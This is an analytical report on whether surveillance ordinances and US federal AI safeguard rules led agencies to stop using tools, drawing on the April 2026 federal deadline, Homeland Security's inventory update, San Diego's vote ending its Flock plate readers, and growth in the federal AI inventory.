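Counting every tool a city withdraws under a surveillance ordinance can overstate the ordinance's effect. If a city withdraws six tools in a year but would have withdrawn four of them anyway, the ordinance caused only two withdrawals, and counting all six triples its apparent effect. The count can also understate the effect, because a department may never propose a tool that it expects the council to refuse.

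The likely effect also depends on what the rule requires besides publication. If an agency only has to publish, nothing changes until somebody reads the document, objects and finds a way to pressure the agency. An approval vote or a mandatory safeguard can stop a tool even if no member of the public has read about it.

### Publication alone

New York's police gave up their first Digidog robot in April 2021, three months after posting their first draft policies under the POST Act. The withdrawal was temporary, and the policies probably had little to do with it. Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance* reports that the backlash followed a viral video of the robot walking beside officers. Before the withdrawal, the police had deployed it about half a dozen times, including in a hostage situation. Southerland thinks the episode might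 have ended differently without the 2020 protests against police violence.

Britain's algorithm register is a good place to study the effect of publication alone, because a department does not need anyone's vote after it publishes a record. The Government Digital Service says it evaluated in March 2026 how well the records increase public understanding of algorithmic tools and trust in the government's use of them. In its summary, it says it analysed published records but gives no findings.

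Higher trust would not show that departments had changed their tools. A reassuring record could raise trust even if the department changed nothing, and a frank record of a bad tool ought to lower it. Researchers also could not measure trust from the records alone. They would have to question people who had read the records and, ideally, a similar group who had not.

### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

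The fullest test of mandatory safeguards came on 3 April 2026, the deadline for American agencies to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and read the inventories that some had updated.

| Agency | What it said or published | High-impact uses visibly stopped |
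|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses and moved four others to pre-deployment or retirement | Up to 4 |
| State | Retired one use that had been in a pilot | 1 |
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short | Unknown, as it named none |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short | Unknown, as it named none |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled a records management system as not high-impact | 0 |
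| Energy | Relabelled two uses as not high-impact | 0 |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use | 0 |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update and did not reply | 0 |

The four tools at Veterans Affairs were about 4% of its deployed high-impact uses. The deadline probably prompted the changes, since a tool in pre-deployment does not yet need the safeguards. But that exemption also gives an agency a reason to relabel a tool and keep using it, and the inventory doesn't show whether staff stopped using the tools.

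The other 90 uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, might matter more. If the department tested one of these tools for the first time and fixed a fault, the rule helped patients even though the tool stayed in use. But if staff only wrote down what they were already doing, the rule changed only the paperwork. Outsiders would need the test results and their dates to tell which happened.

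The Labor Department's statement is weak evidence. The department's new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information, but its earlier inventory did not give risk levels, so it could have stopped using several risky tools or none.

A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but according to NASA's own inventory, the agency was still developing the monitoring and had not completed an independent review. If the tool was in operation, NASA should have stopped using it or obtained a waiver.

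The EPA relabelled its records system after the deadline. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) lists a version dated 7 April, four days late, and another dated 4 May. In April the agency's only deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements. The Department of Energy's two relabelled uses were Copilot products (Microsoft's general-purpose AI assistants) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The lower label is probably right for them, but relabelling them removed a duty without changing what staff could use.

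FedScoop found hardly any waivers. One was for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Department of Energy had labelled this tool not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver.

The five departments that did not reply may have done some of the work without publishing it. One of the five was the Justice Department, and MeriTalk reported before the deadline that the department's FBI had not completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses. Homeland Security had the excuse of a partial government shutdown that had lasted more than 50 days. But agencies had known about the deadline for a year, and the Biden administration had set similar requirements in March 2024.

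### Homeland Security's late update

Homeland Security posted its update, dated 12 June, in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had generally filled in the safeguard sections for its high-impact uses, of which it had more than 50. It had also retired four tools since January, three of them high-impact:

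- Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending;
- an ICE tool for screening job applicants' résumés, in use since January 2026;
- a Coast Guard tool for detecting people in distress in the water.

The fourth was a programming tool that had not gone beyond pre-deployment.

Hurricane Score is the most important of these because a high score marked a person as likely to flee. The department did not explain why it retired the tool. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended, which would be a reason to drop it regardless of disclosure.

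The retirements are weak evidence that the safeguards mattered. The department retired three of its 50 or so high-impact uses but only one of about 185 others. If it had picked the four at random, there would have been about a 4% chance that at least three were high-impact. But high-impact tools also attract more criticism, which could explain the difference. The department also deleted the entry for a tool that helped staff sort travellers' questions, without explanation, so the count of retirements may be incomplete.

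The department had listed ICE's licence plate capture tool as in operation since September 2025. ICE kept the tool but, in the update, moved it back to the pilot stage and deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had been marked "in-progress". Small, short pilots are exempt from the full requirements, so officers may be using the tool just as before.

In one case, by contrast, the Transportation Security Administration raised the label on a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact and described its safeguards. The tool went live on 11 June, though the department considered an appeal process not applicable.

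By a generous count, Veterans Affairs, State and Homeland Security stopped eight high-impact uses, less than 2% of the 445 in the 2025 federal inventory. Labor and NASA may have stopped others. Some of the eight would probably have ended anyway, so the deadline may have caused even fewer to stop.

Fewer tools may need the safeguards in future. The federal personnel office said in August that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact class (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). An agency that followed this advice might be able to use a tool like ICE's résumé screener without the minimum practices.

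### San Diego turns off its cameras

San Diego passed its surveillance ordinance in August 2022. Departments must write a use policy and an impact report, and hold community meetings in each council district where they plan to deploy surveillance technology, according to the San Diego Police Department's *Technology*. The city's Privacy Advisory Board reviews the proposal, and the council votes on it.

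The San Diego council also votes on an annual report about technologies already in use. According to Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review*, the police could keep using licence plate readers only if the council approved this report, a condition it had also set when it adopted its budget.

Flock Safety supplied the plate readers, which worked with 500 streetlight cameras. The council voted for the readers several times before it changed its mind.

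| Date | Decision on the plate readers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Council approves the Flock contract |
| 5 November 2025 | Privacy Advisory Board recommends stopping until the police make changes |
| 12 November 2025 | Council's public safety committee unanimously rejects that advice |
| 9 December 2025 | Council approves continued use, 5–3 |
| About June 2026 | Council majority votes to continue the contract |
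| October 2026 | Council's budget committee votes to end the contract |
| 16 November 2026 | Council withdraws approval, 7–0 |

The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board told the council in its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) that neither Flock nor the police were complying with the ordinance. The board wanted Flock to certify in writing that no outsider had accessed the data, apart from incidents the police had already reported. It also wanted a proper response to residents' complaints. Nobody at the city appeared to be reviewing Flock's security audits, and the audit report the board saw did not cover privacy.

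San Diego police said license plate readers had assisted in more than 600 investigations and led to more than 420 arrests, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). Even the council members who voted against the readers acknowledged that the technology worked. The main objection was that the Trump administration might use the data against immigrants.

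The review process may have led to some restrictions. The San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report 2025* (2026) says the police added safeguards to the plate reader policy because of their work with the board. This is the department's own account, but a count of approvals and refusals would not show such a change.

*San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a KPBS article reposted by PANA, one of the groups suing the city over the cameras, describes how three council members withdrew their support in autumn 2026. Stephen Whitburn did so in October, citing residents' fear of the immigration crackdown. On 12 November, news broke that the police had used the cameras in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly involved. Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert then withdrew their support too,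 which gave opponents six of the nine votes, enough to override a veto. Mayor Todd Gloria promised not to use his veto.

At the November meeting, the San Diego City Council also voted 5–2 to end its approval of the streetlight cameras but let the police keep dozens of other technologies, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). All but two police users lost access to the systems by noon the next day.

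### What the ordinance contributed

The annual review made it easier for the council to act quickly. It was due in December, but the council president moved it up because of news about the internal investigation, and the council voted four days after the news broke. The ordinance had also given the board a formal role, so council members had a detailed list of problems a year before the vote.

But the same process had approved the readers 11 months earlier, when the council already had the board's finding that the police were not complying. The main changes since then were growing fear of immigration enforcement and the news about the tracked officer. *Renewed calls for city to remove license plate readers* (Letoi, 2026) traces that news to a newly released internal affairs report, not to the annual surveillance report.

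The police told NBC that they had used the readers in six investigations of employees and that their use policy allowed this. If they were right, the council had approved a policy that allowed a use some of its members later found unacceptable. The policy was public, but the council did not object to this use until it heard about a real case.

The city had also shut down a camera network before it had an ordinance. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a reposted San Diego Union-Tribune article, reports that the city agreed to spend $30 million on about 3,000 streetlights with cameras and traffic sensors. The police started using the footage in 2018. Privacy and civil rights groups campaigned against this, and the city had shut off the whole system by late summer 2020.

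KPBS reported that 20 places across the country voted in 2025 to disable, reject or end the use of Flock's technology. A council can normally cancel a contract without a surveillance ordinance, and San Diego's budget committee had already voted to end the city's contract with Flock.

The ordinance probably led San Diego to decide earlier, but the decision passed because of the controversy. Without the ordinance, the cameras might have stayed on until the contract or the budget next came up, or they might have been shut off sooner. In December 2025 Campillo defended the cameras partly by citing the strength of the city's use policy, so the safeguards may have helped keep them in use for another year.

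### Oakland and other cities with advisory boards

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, like San Diego's board, reviews departments' proposals and advises the council, which makes the decision. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021) reports that Oakland requires approval before a department acquires surveillance technology, as well as a use policy and annual reports. The city also bans non-disclosure agreements with vendors and lets affected people sue.

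Those powers could change what Oakland deploys, but the text of the law does not show how often they have. The council's votes would not fully show this either, because if the commission persuaded the police to shorten a data retention period before the vote, the council's record would show only an approval. A useful count would list every proposal, what changed between its first draft and final version, and whether the department withdrew it.

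Approvals alone are hard to interpret. In December 2025, San Diego's council approved all 54 of the police policies before it, 52 of them unanimously. The council might have approved whatever the police proposed, or the police might have proposed only tools and rules they knew it would accept. Eleven months later, the council withdrew approval from two technologies, which was less than 4% of the total if it was still reviewing about 54.

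Southerland studied cities where an independent community body advises on police surveillance, including Oakland, Berkeley, San Francisco and Seattle. Southerland drew on media reports, public records and conversations with people who carry out the cities' surveillance oversight laws, and concluded that, apart from outright bans on particular technologies, there is "scant evidence" that these laws have been central in stopping police surveillance tools.

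Southerland wants to abolish police surveillance and sets a demanding test. A law that led the police to delete data sooner, for example, would fail it because the law would not have stopped a tool. The study also predates San Diego's 2026 vote, a partial counterexample, though the ordinance was only one of several causes.

DeGroff and Cahn were more hopeful in 2021. They wrote that early compliance appeared to give the public more insight and cities more control. The two conclusions are compatible, because a city can gain the power to refuse a tool and rarely use it. Many of the laws were also new at the time.

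Southerland also takes seriously the objection that these laws could entrench surveillance. Once a council has approved a tool after public meetings and an expert review, the police can answer critics by pointing to that process. If this happens often, a surveillance ordinance could increase the number of tools that stay in use. Campillo's defence of the plate readers slightly supports the objection, although Campillo later voted to end their use.

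### Why the federal inventory grew by both 70% and 105%

American agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in their 2025 inventories. Some sources report growth of about 70% since 2024 and others 105%, because they use different 2024 totals.

| 2024 total | Agencies | Uses | Growth to 3,611 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First consolidated list | 37 | 1,757 | 105.5% |
| Later, fuller list | 41 | 2,133 | 69.3% |

GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) uses the lower total for 2024, which FedScoop reported when the White House released the first list. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives the higher total, 2,133. The 70% figure is better because it compares the 2025 inventory with the more complete 2024 list. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) wrongly describes 3,611 as more than double 2,133,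 when it is more than double only the lower total.

FedScoop reports that NASA listed 425 uses for 2025, up from 18 the year before. Those 407 extra entries account for 28% of the total increase since the fuller 2024 list. Without NASA, the inventory grew by 51%. NASA has only one high-impact use, so the length of its list is also a poor measure of risk.

Some of the growth reflects better reporting. Brookings found that nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025, and that the White House had clarified its reporting instructions in both 2024 and 2025. Agencies can also report a tool's use long after it begins. Homeland Security's July update listed June 2025 as the start date for an ICE translation tool used in immigration interviews, which the January inventory had listed as pre-deployment.

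Some of the growth almost certainly comes from new use, as much of it did at the tax service. Researchers could separate the two causes across the government by sorting entries by start date, as GAO did for the tax service, but missing dates would limit the analysis.

Inventories also list tools that are not in operation. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 uses, about half. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), Sanders and Schneier object to the growth of the list, so they are partly objecting to plans. That is a reasonable use of an inventory, since people have a better chance of stopping a tool before an agency deploys it.

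The number of high-impact uses grew 27%, from 351 under the 2024 categories to 445, but their share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Agencies may have been more cautious about tools that require safeguards, or they may have added mostly office software. The definition of high-impact also changed between the two inventories, which may explain some of the difference.

It is unclear from these totals whether disclosure has led agencies to deploy less AI. AI has spread quickly in most large organisations, and federal agencies might have adopted even more of it without an inventory. Some of the inventory's growth could also come from better compliance with the disclosure rule.

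### Comparing places with and without the rules

Southerland's study covers only cities with surveillance laws, and the April deadline applied to all the agencies FedScoop questioned, so neither source provides a comparison group. To estimate the effect of a rule, researchers need similar places or agencies that the rule does not cover.

Flock's contracts would suit such a study. Researchers could list the cities that had a contract at the start of 2025, record which required an approval vote on surveillance technology, and see which later cancelled. Suppose 4 of 40 cities with such an ordinance cancelled, and 20 of 1,000 without one did. The cancellation rates would be 10% and 2%, but the ordinances might not have caused the difference. Cities that pass surveillance ordinances probably have more residents who object to surveillance, and those residents would have campaigned against the cameras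 anyway.

Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing changes over time in cities that passed an ordinance with changes in similar cities that did not, or by comparing cities where an ordinance narrowly passed with cities where one narrowly failed. A scandal in one city could still affect the results, as the tracking of the officer did in San Diego.

Researchers should also measure restrictions, such as how long police can keep license plate data. KPBS reported in 2025 that San Diego's police could keep it for 30 days, the shortest period in the county. The limit was one year in Chula Vista and several other places, and two years in Escondido. San Diego's ordinance might explain its short limit, but La Mesa and National City also had 30-day limits. Researchers would first need to know what rules those two cities had and when each limit took effect.
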